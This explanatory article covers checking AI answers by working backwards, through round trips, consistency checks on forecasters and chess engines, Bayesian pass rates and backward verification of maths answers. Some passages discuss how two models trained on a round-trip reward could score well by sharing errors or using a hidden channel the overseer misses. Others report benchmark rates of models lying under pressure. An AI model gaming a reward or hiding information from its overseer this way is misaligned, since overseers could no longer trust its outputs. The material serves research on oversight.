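# Checking AI answers by working backwards: inverse problems, round trips and cross-examination

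## Checking an answer by working backwards

Backward checks test an answer that nobody at hand can verify directly. The *overseer*, either a person or an AI system weaker than the one that produced the answer, must decide whether to accept it. The overseer starts from the answer and checks whether it leads back to the question, whether it fits with other answers from the same source, or whether the answerer can defend it when pressed. Schoolchildren do something similar when they check a subtraction by adding. Researchers have returned to the idea because AI systems now give answers that their users could not have worked out themselves.

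The cleanest case comes from arithmetic. RSA-896 is a number of 270 digits, one of a series that the company RSA Security made by multiplying two secret primes and published as a challenge: find the primes. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, printed two factors of 135 digits each, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude on 19 September. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the search at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, a GPU-year being one graphics processor running for a year. Checking the result takes a moment, and a reader can begin by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391; RSA-896 ends in 391. That much proves little, since plenty of wrong pairs would also end correctly. But a computer compares the other 267 digits in well under a second, and if they all match, the two numbers are factors of RSA-896, whoever or whatever produced them. (Whether they are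 also prime is a separate question, with a quick test of its own.)

The overseer does not need to know how the answerer found the answer. Earlier the same month, an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". His only explanation of his method was a remark about paper and pencil, which was probably a joke. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that one division was enough to confirm the claim.

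The *forward problem* is the task as posed, from input to answer, which in this example means finding the factors of the long number. The *backward problem* is to recover all or part of the input from the answer, which here means multiplying the factors. A *round trip* solves the forward problem, then the backward one, and compares what was recovered with the original input. Many papers call this cycle consistency.

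Two features make the factoring check reliable. Factors are by definition numbers that multiply to give the original number, so no wrong answer can pass. The overseer also does the multiplication with tools that are independent of the machine that found the factors. Most backward checks that people would like to use on AI systems lack at least one of these features, and many lack both.

### When there is nothing to multiply

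Tasks differ greatly in how hard it is to check an answer compared with producing one. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as a case where checking is much easier, since a finished grid takes seconds to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do. Other answers are much harder to check than to produce, such as a proposed diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can invent in a minute but which would take years to test.

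Translation is an intermediate case. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) points out that really verifying a translated paragraph means translating it oneself. For an overseer who cannot read the target language, the obvious remedy is to have a second system translate the text back. The essay calls this sort of arrangement circular, because if checking is nearly as hard as solving, it is unclear how much credibility a second model adds.

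Suppose an English speaker wants to thank a German host for a gift, and the machine translates "Thank you for the gift" as "Danke für das Gift", which means "Thank you for the poison". If the system that translates back also confuses the German *Gift* with the English "gift", it returns the original sentence exactly, and the round trip doesn't reveal the mistake. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that the forward and backward systems make in the same way, so that it cancels out.

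For some questions, unlike in translation, nobody knows the right answer. A neural network processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and no person knows what a given list stands for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written explanation and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. The researchers count an explanation as good if the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. They also warn that explanations can be wrong. One explanation included the false claim that the text under study contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Reading the text was enough to catch that mistake, but a false claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no text to check it against.

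The text in that example served as an *anchor*, a fact or case whose right answer the overseer knows independently of the model being checked. Anchors matter because a round trip compares one output with another, and two outputs can match even when both are wrong.

These situations are no longer unusual. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code long. No one can read that much, and the certificate of correctness in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) rests on programs that checked the proof mechanically. Its new ideas still need to be explained. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found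 weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose, and they named no algorithm, so an outside reader cannot check the claim by working backwards.

### Recovery, agreement and defence

When an overseer cannot check an answer directly, one alternative is *recovery*, which means reconstructing the input from the answer, as in the round trips above. Recovery can be partial, so the overseer might ask for only one number or one clause of the original question.

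Another demand is *agreement* among answers to related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecaster who assigns a 50% chance to Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup. That forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament otherwise. One need know nothing about football to see this. In general terms, the overseer looks for a relation P among questions that guarantees a relation Q among their true answers, whatever those answers are:

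P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here the x's are the questions and the y's are the unknown true answers. If P holds and the model's own answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the overseer does not learn which. The paper reports violations of this kind even in a chess engine that plays far above human level. The method can expose a mistake without an anchor, but it needs one to show that any particular answer is right.

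The overseer can also ask the model for the steps that led to its answer and have it defend them under questioning. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that a person who cannot certify a 50-page proof may still be able to judge whether one disputed step follows from the step before. In their protocol, rival models search an answer for errors and must back each accusation with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test. The answerer may reply, and a panel of other models then votes on the accusation. Human judges step in only when the panel splits, and they rule on the narrow claim in dispute, not the whole answer.

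This works best where errors can be shown with short, checkable evidence, as they usually can in mathematics and programming. It works poorly for matters of taste. Even in mathematics, a verified witness shows that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that these critics did not find a fault they could prove in the time they had. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this by defining an answer as "critique-resilient" relative to a particular set of critics and budget, so stronger critics might still find a fault in it.

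*Cross-examination* means asking the answerer, or separate copies of it, further questions to expose contradictions. It can serve both agreement and defence. Investigators interview suspects in separate rooms so that they can't match their stories, and separate copies help for the same reason: a copy that hasn't seen the other's reply can't adjust its own to match. Unlike two suspects, though, copies of a model have learned from the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes even without coordinating.

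In any of these cases, a pass is stronger evidence that the answer is right when wrong answers pass less often. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by comparing how often right and wrong answers pass.

### Consistent, correct and honest

Passing a backward check mainly shows that a model's outputs are *consistent*, meaning that they agree with one another. The outputs may still not be *correct*, which requires them to agree with the facts, and the model may not be *honest*, which requires it to say what it takes to be true. The translator that wrote *Gift* was consistent and, as far as anyone could tell, honest, but it was wrong.

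Greater consistency can even go with more errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a test on a catalogue of serious medical mistakes validated by clinicians, with the same clinical situation presented in superficially different forms. Across 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept, the more self-consistent models were more likely to reproduce the known mistakes, after controlling for their benchmark knowledge of medicine. This pattern held between models but not within a single model, where greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on it. The result is therefore no reason to prefer an erratic model, but it does count against choosing a model for its consistency and assuming that it will also be accurate.

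Honesty is harder to pin down, because it requires some account of what a model takes to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, offer a practical one. They take a proposition whose truth they already know, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the replies agree, they count the common reply as the model's belief, B. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, and record what it states, S. With T for the truth, the definitions are short:

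- the model is accurate if B = T
- it lies if S ≠ B, in a setting where the statement is meant to convince someone.

An evasive reply, or a set of neutral replies that disagree, counts as neither honest nor a lie. None of the 30 models tested, all now superseded, was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

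This procedure treats consistency as a stand-in for belief, a weakness that backward checks share. A model that gave the same false answer to the neutral questions as it gave under pressure would score as mistaken, not as lying, even if the truth was represented somewhere inside it. An anchor would show that the answer is false, but not why the model gave it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, acknowledges that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

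### Sampling and reward

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T now stands for *temperature*, a setting that the user or developer chooses. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy sampling. At higher temperatures, the model chooses less likely tokens more often, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

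An overseer can look for agreement simply by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a technique known as self-consistency. An unsure model is expected to vary its answers, so agreement is taken as a sign that it knows the answer, and it often is. But in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that the model repeated every time, with 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all matching the greedy answer in meaning. In two families of models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the repeated errors held steady or became slightly more common. Asking again therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes.

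Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing anything else, drawing eight samples per question at temperature 0.6. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched was 0.38 with reasoning off and 0.51 with it on. The chance rose in all ten such comparisons. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, so these results don't justify switching it off. But when a model is wrong with reasoning on, checking whether its samples agree is less likely to reveal the error.

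Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model's errors were unanimous. This suggests that a different model should run the backward step of a check.

Unlike sampling, *reinforcement learning* changes the model. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can be based on a person's rating, a set of software tests, another model's assessment or a round trip. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), who developed Anthropic's method for explaining activations, used a round trip to train both halves of the system, rewarding accurate reconstruction.

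*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes, as a law, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A backward check would extend such training to tasks that have no answer key. But the training process has access only to the score. This is harmless with factoring, because only true factors earn the reward. If a translator and a back-translator train together on the round trip, they can raise their score by translating better, but also by settling on the same wrong word for something or by using a *hidden channel*, which is information in the translation that its reader does not notice but the back-translator can use.

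## What a failed check proves and what a passed check is worth

A failed consistency check can prove that something is wrong, but passing one doesn't prove that any answer is right. Fluri and colleagues use questions related in a way that guarantees a certain relation among the true answers. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, even where people dispute what the right answer is. When the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, it refused bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

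When Q holds, the answer may still be false, because false answers can also satisfy Q and the overseer has tried only some of the possible questions. Fluri and colleagues compare this to software testing, where finding no bugs does not mean there are none.

Even a failure proves something only if P guarantees Q. The rules of probability guarantee that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. But a reworded question may describe a slightly different event, and then a different answer is no contradiction. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword their questions and checked the rewordings by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some bad ones.

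### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

In 2023, when Fluri and colleagues did this work, chess was one of the few tasks at which machines were far better than any person. Anyone can see who won a game, but no human can reliably say whether the engine valued a particular position correctly. Under the rules of chess, however, certain pairs of positions must have the same value, and a beginner can recognise them.

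The main experiment used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. It searches ahead from a position for a set number of steps, 400 by default in these tests, and outputs a value between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win). The researchers changed each position in a way that should not matter and recorded how much the value changed, after allowing for whose turn it was.

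| Change to the position | Positions tested | Value moved by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

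The researchers used random positions for the boards without pawns because such positions are rare in master games. They tested each of these boards under seven rotations and reflections and kept the largest difference, so each had seven chances to fail. The other positions came from a database of real games. Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%). In one master game the engine recommended a move for Black that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

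Giving the engine eight times as many search steps, 3,200 instead of 400, reduced the failures on recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The researchers also replaced random boards with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards that produced the largest contradictions. With the engine at 1,600 steps, random search found a difference above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found one in 0.08% to 0.2%. So the rate of serious contradictions found in the same engine depends on how researchers search for them.

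Consistency is also a poor measure of playing strength. The researchers tuned two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to play about as well as Leela. One version used a neural network, and the other used hand-written rules and searched far more positions to reach the same strength. Playing the recommended move shifted the value by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions for the neural network version and in 1.6% for the version with hand-written rules. An engine that valued every position at zero would be useless, but it would pass all four checks.

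### The value of a pass

How much a pass is worth depends on how often wrong answers pass too. Suppose that the overseer gives an answer a probability p of being right before the check. Let a be the chance that a right answer passes and b the chance that a wrong one does. The second number is the *false acceptance rate*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

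Pr(right, given a pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If half of 1,000 answers are right (p = 0.5), and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones pass. An answer that passes is therefore right with probability 450/600, or 0.75. If the check instead passes 80% of the wrong answers, 400 of them pass and the probability falls to 450/850, or about 0.53. The overseer then learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the check still passes 90% of right answers.

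The same calculation is easier in odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × a/b

The likelihood ratio is a/b, which is 3 for the first check and 1.125 for the second. Since a cannot exceed 1, lowering b usually helps more than raising a. If every right answer passed the first check, the probability that an answer is right after a pass would be 0.77 rather than 0.75. Halving the false acceptance rate to 15% instead would raise it to 0.86.

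The starting probability also matters. If only one answer in ten is right before the check, a pass at a ratio of 3 raises the probability to just 0.25. This is a problem for hard questions, where people most want a check but the model is less likely to be right.

In the first example, 50 right answers and 350 wrong ones fail the check, so an answer that fails still has a 0.125 probability of being right. This is consistent with the proof above, because a violation proves only that some answer in the set is wrong. The mistake may be in the reply to the second question or in the backward step, rather than in the answer the overseer cares about.

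Extra checks can help a great deal or not at all, depending on how independent they are. Checks are independent if wrong answers that pass one are no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next, and the same holds for right answers. If an answer passes three independent checks, each with a ratio of 3, its odds of being right rise from 1:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 0.96. If every answer that passes one check passes all of them, the probability stays at the 0.75 reached after the first check, however many the overseer runs. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 80% of the wrong answers that passed the first check also pass the second, as do 90% of the right ones. The second pass then raises the probability only from 0.75 to 0.77.

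### How wrong answers get through

A backward step that throws information away can cause false acceptance. For example, a model might split a $100 bill among five departments according to how much each one used, and the overseer might check the split by adding up the shares. The right split adds up to $100, but so do about 4.6 million other splits in whole dollars. The check therefore catches arithmetic errors but cannot detect that the model charged the wrong department.

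Symmetry causes trouble when the overseer checks whether many answers agree. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that take both images and text. Each model received one view of a scene and answered questions about which objects would be left of, right of, in front of or behind others from different viewpoints. The researchers then computed whether any single arrangement of the objects could make all of the model's answers about the scene true. If one could, they called the scene realizable.

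This check is very sensitive to scattered errors. When the researchers reversed a random 1% of the correct answers for the computer-generated scenes, only 36.4% of scenes still passed. With 10% reversed, 0.1% did. But a scene can pass even if the model gets every answer wrong by swapping left with right and front with behind. The swapped answers describe a possible arrangement, because they match the same objects seen from the opposite side.

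The models' own answers often passed while containing errors. When each prompt held a single scene, 46.3% of the computer-generated scenes were realizable, but 43.0% were realizable with at least one error and only 3.3% were entirely right. This standard is strict, since a scene came with 57 questions on average and a single mistake made it wrong. About 44% of the wrong scenes passed, compared with all of the right ones, so the likelihood ratio was 2.2. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that a scene is entirely right from 3.3% to about 7%.

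A simpler check in the same study was a literal round trip. The researchers asked about a pair of objects from the original viewpoint, then reworded the question and asked it again after the observer had turned 360 degrees. For photographs of real rooms, the two answers matched in 97.9% of cases, but both were right in only 62.0%, so at least 94% of the cases with a wrong answer passed the check. A match raises the probability that both answers are right from 62% to about 63%. Both questions appeared in the same prompt, so a model could match its first answer by repeating it. Separate prompts would have made the test harder.

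The hardest errors to catch are those that the forward and backward steps share. Suppose a shop sells a shirt for $20 after taking 20% off, and a customer asks a model for the original price. The model wrongly treats the discount as 20% of the sale price, adds $4 to $20 and answers $24. If it makes the same mistake when working backwards, it subtracts $4, gets $20 and accepts the wrong answer. A checker that correctly takes 20% off the original price would compute $24 × 0.8 = $19.20 and reject the answer. The correct answer is $25, since $25 × 0.8 = $20. The false acceptance rate for this mistake is therefore 100% if the checker also makes it and zero otherwise.

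Measuring how much shared error a comparison misses requires questions whose exact answers are known. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which the right probability of an event follows from stated counts and evidence. They asked for the same probability in two formats. In one world, where the right probability was about 0.694, a commercial service called Jev gave 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in the other.

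If two estimates of the same quantity differ, at least one is wrong, and their average error is at least half the gap between them. Here the gap is 0.13, so an overseer who sees only the two numbers can be sure the average error is at least 0.065. The actual average error was larger, 0.211, because both estimates were too high. Across the four systems in the main study, Chen and Li found that disagreement accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error. An overseer could not detect the rest without knowing the right answer.

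### What it proves to recover every input

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has language models write puzzles automatically and filters them by whether a round trip returns every input exactly. Each puzzle is based on a rule that turns one pattern of symbols into another. The model that invents the rule writes a program f to apply it and a second program g to undo it, and a computer checks that g(f(x)) = x for each test input.

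The paper proves in two lines that if g recovers each input from f's output, then f loses no information. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ gave the same output, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂). Applying g to both sides gives x₁ = x₂, so different inputs never share an output. A rule that keeps only the last digit of a number cannot pass, because 15, 25 and 35 all become 5 and no program can tell which one it started from. The check also catches ordinary bugs, such as a second program that failed to reverse a rotation made by the first. Strictly, the proof covers only the inputs tested, and Ma and colleagues assume that it extends to the rest.

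The paper concludes that a puzzle which passes has a unique solution. This is true in the narrow sense that a program without randomness gives one output per input, but that would be true without the round trip. A solver who sees only a few examples may still find several rules that fit them, as the paper acknowledges, and it appeals to simplicity to choose among them.

Recovery also doesn't show that f is the *right* rule. If the written description says to shift each letter forward by three places and the program shifts it back by three, a suitable g will undo the shift and the test will pass. Ten inputs can be matched one-to-one with ten outputs in 3,628,800 ways, all of which have an inverse, but a given description fits only one. A program that returns its input unchanged also passes. Ma and colleagues therefore have another language model judge whether the code matches the description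 and throw out trivial puzzles. The round trip can run without anyone's judgment, but checking whether the program does what it should still depends on a model that might be mistaken.

Recovering the question proves much more if the overseer already has the right backward map, h, and does not let the answerer supply it. Suppose h takes each right answer back to its question and never takes two different answers to the same question. If h takes a model's answer y back to x, then y must be the right answer to x, because h also takes the right answer back to x. Multiplying by 0.8 meets both conditions for the price of the shirt. Adding up the departments' shares fails the second, because many splits have the same total. The model's mistaken rule fails the first, because it gives the wrong sale prices, even though it gives a different one for each original price.

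### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Forecasting has become the main testing ground for these ideas, because an overseer can check today whether forecasts for 2028 fit together but must wait to see whether they come true. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives a version of a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of stated probabilities either fits some well-defined probability distribution or allows a combination of bets that is certain to profit at the forecaster's expense, but never both. Passing every possible coherence check therefore proves only that some distribution fits the forecasts, not that the distribution is sensible. Andrews remarks that a coherent model's beliefs "could be terrible". A forecaster who is certain that the away side will win every football match can be perfectly coherent.

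Only testing can show whether consistency goes with accuracy in practice. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models, some with more than one style of prompt, on ten checks. It measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

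The table gives the correlation between violations and Brier scores across forecasters, on questions from prediction websites and on questions that a model wrote from news articles. A high correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The middle column, which follows from the conditions themselves, shows whether answering 50% to every question would pass.

| Check | Condition on the probabilities | Does always answering 50% pass? | Prediction websites | News articles |
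|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of A get the same probability | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) if A implies B | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | Pr(A and B) lies within the limits set by Pr(A) and Pr(B) | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | Pr(A or B) lies within the limits set by Pr(A) and Pr(B) | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
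| And–or | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | Pr(A) is the weighted average of its values given B and given not B | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | the same with three events | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

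More consistent forecasters were more accurate overall, and the two conditional checks correlated most strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% fails both checks. This fits the Bayesian calculation, because a check that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything has a high false acceptance rate. The evidence is thin, though. Paleka and colleagues had a limited selection of forecasters, all from 2024 or earlier, and they note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 for the prediction websites and 0.38 for the news articles.

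Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues put related questions to GPT-4o-mini and adjusted its answers until they fitted together. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with GPT-4. When they told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together, serious violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

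Conversely, training a model to predict real outcomes can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that this training reduced violations by 15% for one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues. The model improved most on the "and" and "consequence" checks but got worse on negation.

Newer models pass the easier checks so often that these may no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two such checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. But success on one check is weak evidence of success on another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone, yet in 29.2% of cases its forecasts moved the wrong way when they should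 have risen or fallen steadily with some quantity in the question. Of the models tested there, Mistral Large made the first mistake most often, in 10% of cases, but the second least often, in 27.8%.

Chen and Li's artificial worlds separate accuracy from consistency more cleanly because the right probabilities are known exactly. When they asked for a full set of probabilities, a system called Kev was more accurate on average than one called Jev. But when they asked separately about an event and its opposite, the sum of Kev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev. Anyone who used that check to choose between the systems would have picked Jev, the less accurate one.

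*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to explain why repairing an inconsistency is harder than finding it. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the change makes it worse.

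Even in that second case, the sum of the two forecasts' squared errors falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Any smallest-change repair brings the forecasts closer to the truth as a pair, because the true probabilities are themselves consistent. But the one forecast that somebody wants to use may still become less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on 1,587 questions, starting from forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to web search. The smallest-change method removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Their own method trains a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise those forecasts together. It reduced violations by 82% to 90%, depending on the type, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

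When they removed the part of the training that penalises inconsistency, the model's forecasts were less consistent but just as accurate, with a gain of 9.7%, not significantly different from the full method's 9.3%. When they kept that penalty but removed the written reasoning, violations still fell by about 80%, but the gain in accuracy shrank to 2.7%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from reading the evidence behind the forecasts, which the model could use whether or not its training penalised inconsistency.

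## Recovering the question from the answer

In the shirt problem, the overseer could work backwards by hand, multiplying the answer by 0.8 to see whether the result matched the sale price. Most questions have no such rule, so researchers have asked language models to do the backward step themselves. The best-studied method is to hide a number in a word problem, give the model a candidate answer and see whether it can work out the hidden number.

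### Hiding a number

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, tried this on two models of the GPT-3 generation. The model first solves the problem several times. It then rewrites the question and each candidate answer as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam", which joins the other facts of the problem. One number in those facts is replaced by X, and the model has to find X. The procedure hides every number in turn and repeats the whole exercise several times. A candidate's score is the number of successful recoveries:

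score(c) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[x̂ₚᵣ(c) = xᵣ]

Here xᵣ is the r-th number in the question, x̂ₚᵣ(c) is the model's p-th attempt to recover it from candidate c, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The method selects the candidate with the highest score. Scoring requires no answer key because the hidden numbers all appear in the original question.

A later method, FOBAR (forward-backward reasoning), is simpler and also uses the original vote. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, dropped the rewriting step, where the model could make mistakes. Instead, they append a fixed sentence to the question, stating the candidate answer and asking for the unknown x.

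In one of their examples, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69 and the task is to find the smallest. The right answer is 21, since 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. Of 40 attempts, 16 gave 21 and 24 gave 23, the middle number, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The method then hides the 69 and has the model work out the total from each answer. The model gets 69 in all ten attempts when given 21, but when given 23 it adds 23, 25 and 27 and gets 75 every time.

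To combine the two kinds of evidence, let F(c) be the share of forward attempts that gave candidate c, and let Z(c) be the number of times the model recovered a hidden number from it. Then

B(c) = (Z(c) + ε) / Σ (Z(c′) + ε)

combined score = F(c)^α × B(c)^(1−α)

The sum runs over all the candidates, and ε is a tiny number (10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero. Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the vote and the backward score equal weight. In the example, 21 scores √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, and 23 scores about 0.00002. A candidate that never leads back to a hidden number is practically eliminated, however many votes it had, as long as some other candidate does lead back to one. If no candidate does, B is the same for all of them and the candidate with the most votes wins.

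Some numbers in a question cannot be recovered even from a right answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana earns $13 an hour and worked 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the task is to find her weekend earnings. The answer is $169 however many hours she worked on Friday.

In the same problem, the result of the check depends on how the model reads the question in the backward step. Suppose the model counts Friday as part of the weekend and answers $286 instead of the correct $169. If it reads the question correctly on the way back, it recovers three of the four numbers from $169 and none from $286. But if it makes the same mistake again, which is called a shared error, it recovers all four numbers from $286 and none from $169, so the wrong answer gets the higher score.

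### What the check adds to a vote

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on six sets of mathematical word problems. The table shows average accuracy with their basic style of prompt.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Backward score alone | Vote and backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 76.6% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.7% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
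| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

The gain over a majority vote shrinks from 2.1 percentage points for the weakest model to 0.3 for GPT-4. A second prompt style produced almost the same pattern, with gains of 1.8, 1.0 and 0.3 points. Because of the cost, the researchers ran each experiment only once, so the gain for GPT-4 could easily be chance. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the combined method had the same accuracy as the vote in five of six comparisons.

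The earlier method had added even less. Compared with taking a single answer, it raised the accuracy of the model code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. When Weng and colleagues added it to a majority vote, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. They made 16 such comparisons, with two models and eight sets of questions, and in 15 of them the gain was less than half a percentage point.

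A check can only choose among the answers the model has produced. In one set of tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, majority voting got 505 problems wrong, and for 211 of them no sampled solution was right. The backward check corrected a net 54 of the other 294.

The check is also fairly weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the six sets, models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right candidate as from a wrong one, so a single recovery has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Jiang and colleagues made eight attempts for each hidden number, but attempts by the same model are not independent checks. At eight attempts per number, a question with three numbers and two candidate answers needs 48 extra calls to the model.

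### When the backward step is at fault

Working backwards can be harder than answering the question. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) gave models word problems with one number blanked out, along with the correct answers, and asked for the missing number. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the GSM8K problems in the usual direction but found the missing number in only 38.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 58.4% to 10.8% on GSM8K and from 97.0% to 14.5% on MultiArith, an easier set.

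In word problems, unlike in factoring, working backwards is often harder than working forwards. A model can solve a word problem forwards by following the story and calculating as it goes, but to work backwards it has to set up an equation and solve it. Deb and colleagues suggest that models may also have seen fewer backward problems in training.

These figures make a failed check very weak evidence. Suppose GPT-4 answers a GSM8K problem and then tries once to recover a hidden number. Its answer has a 92.8% chance of being right before the check, but a right answer fails 61.4% of the time. Even if every wrong answer also fails, the probability that a failed answer is right is

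(0.928 × 0.614) / (0.928 × 0.614 + 0.072) ≈ 0.89

An overseer who threw out every answer that failed would be throwing out mostly right ones.

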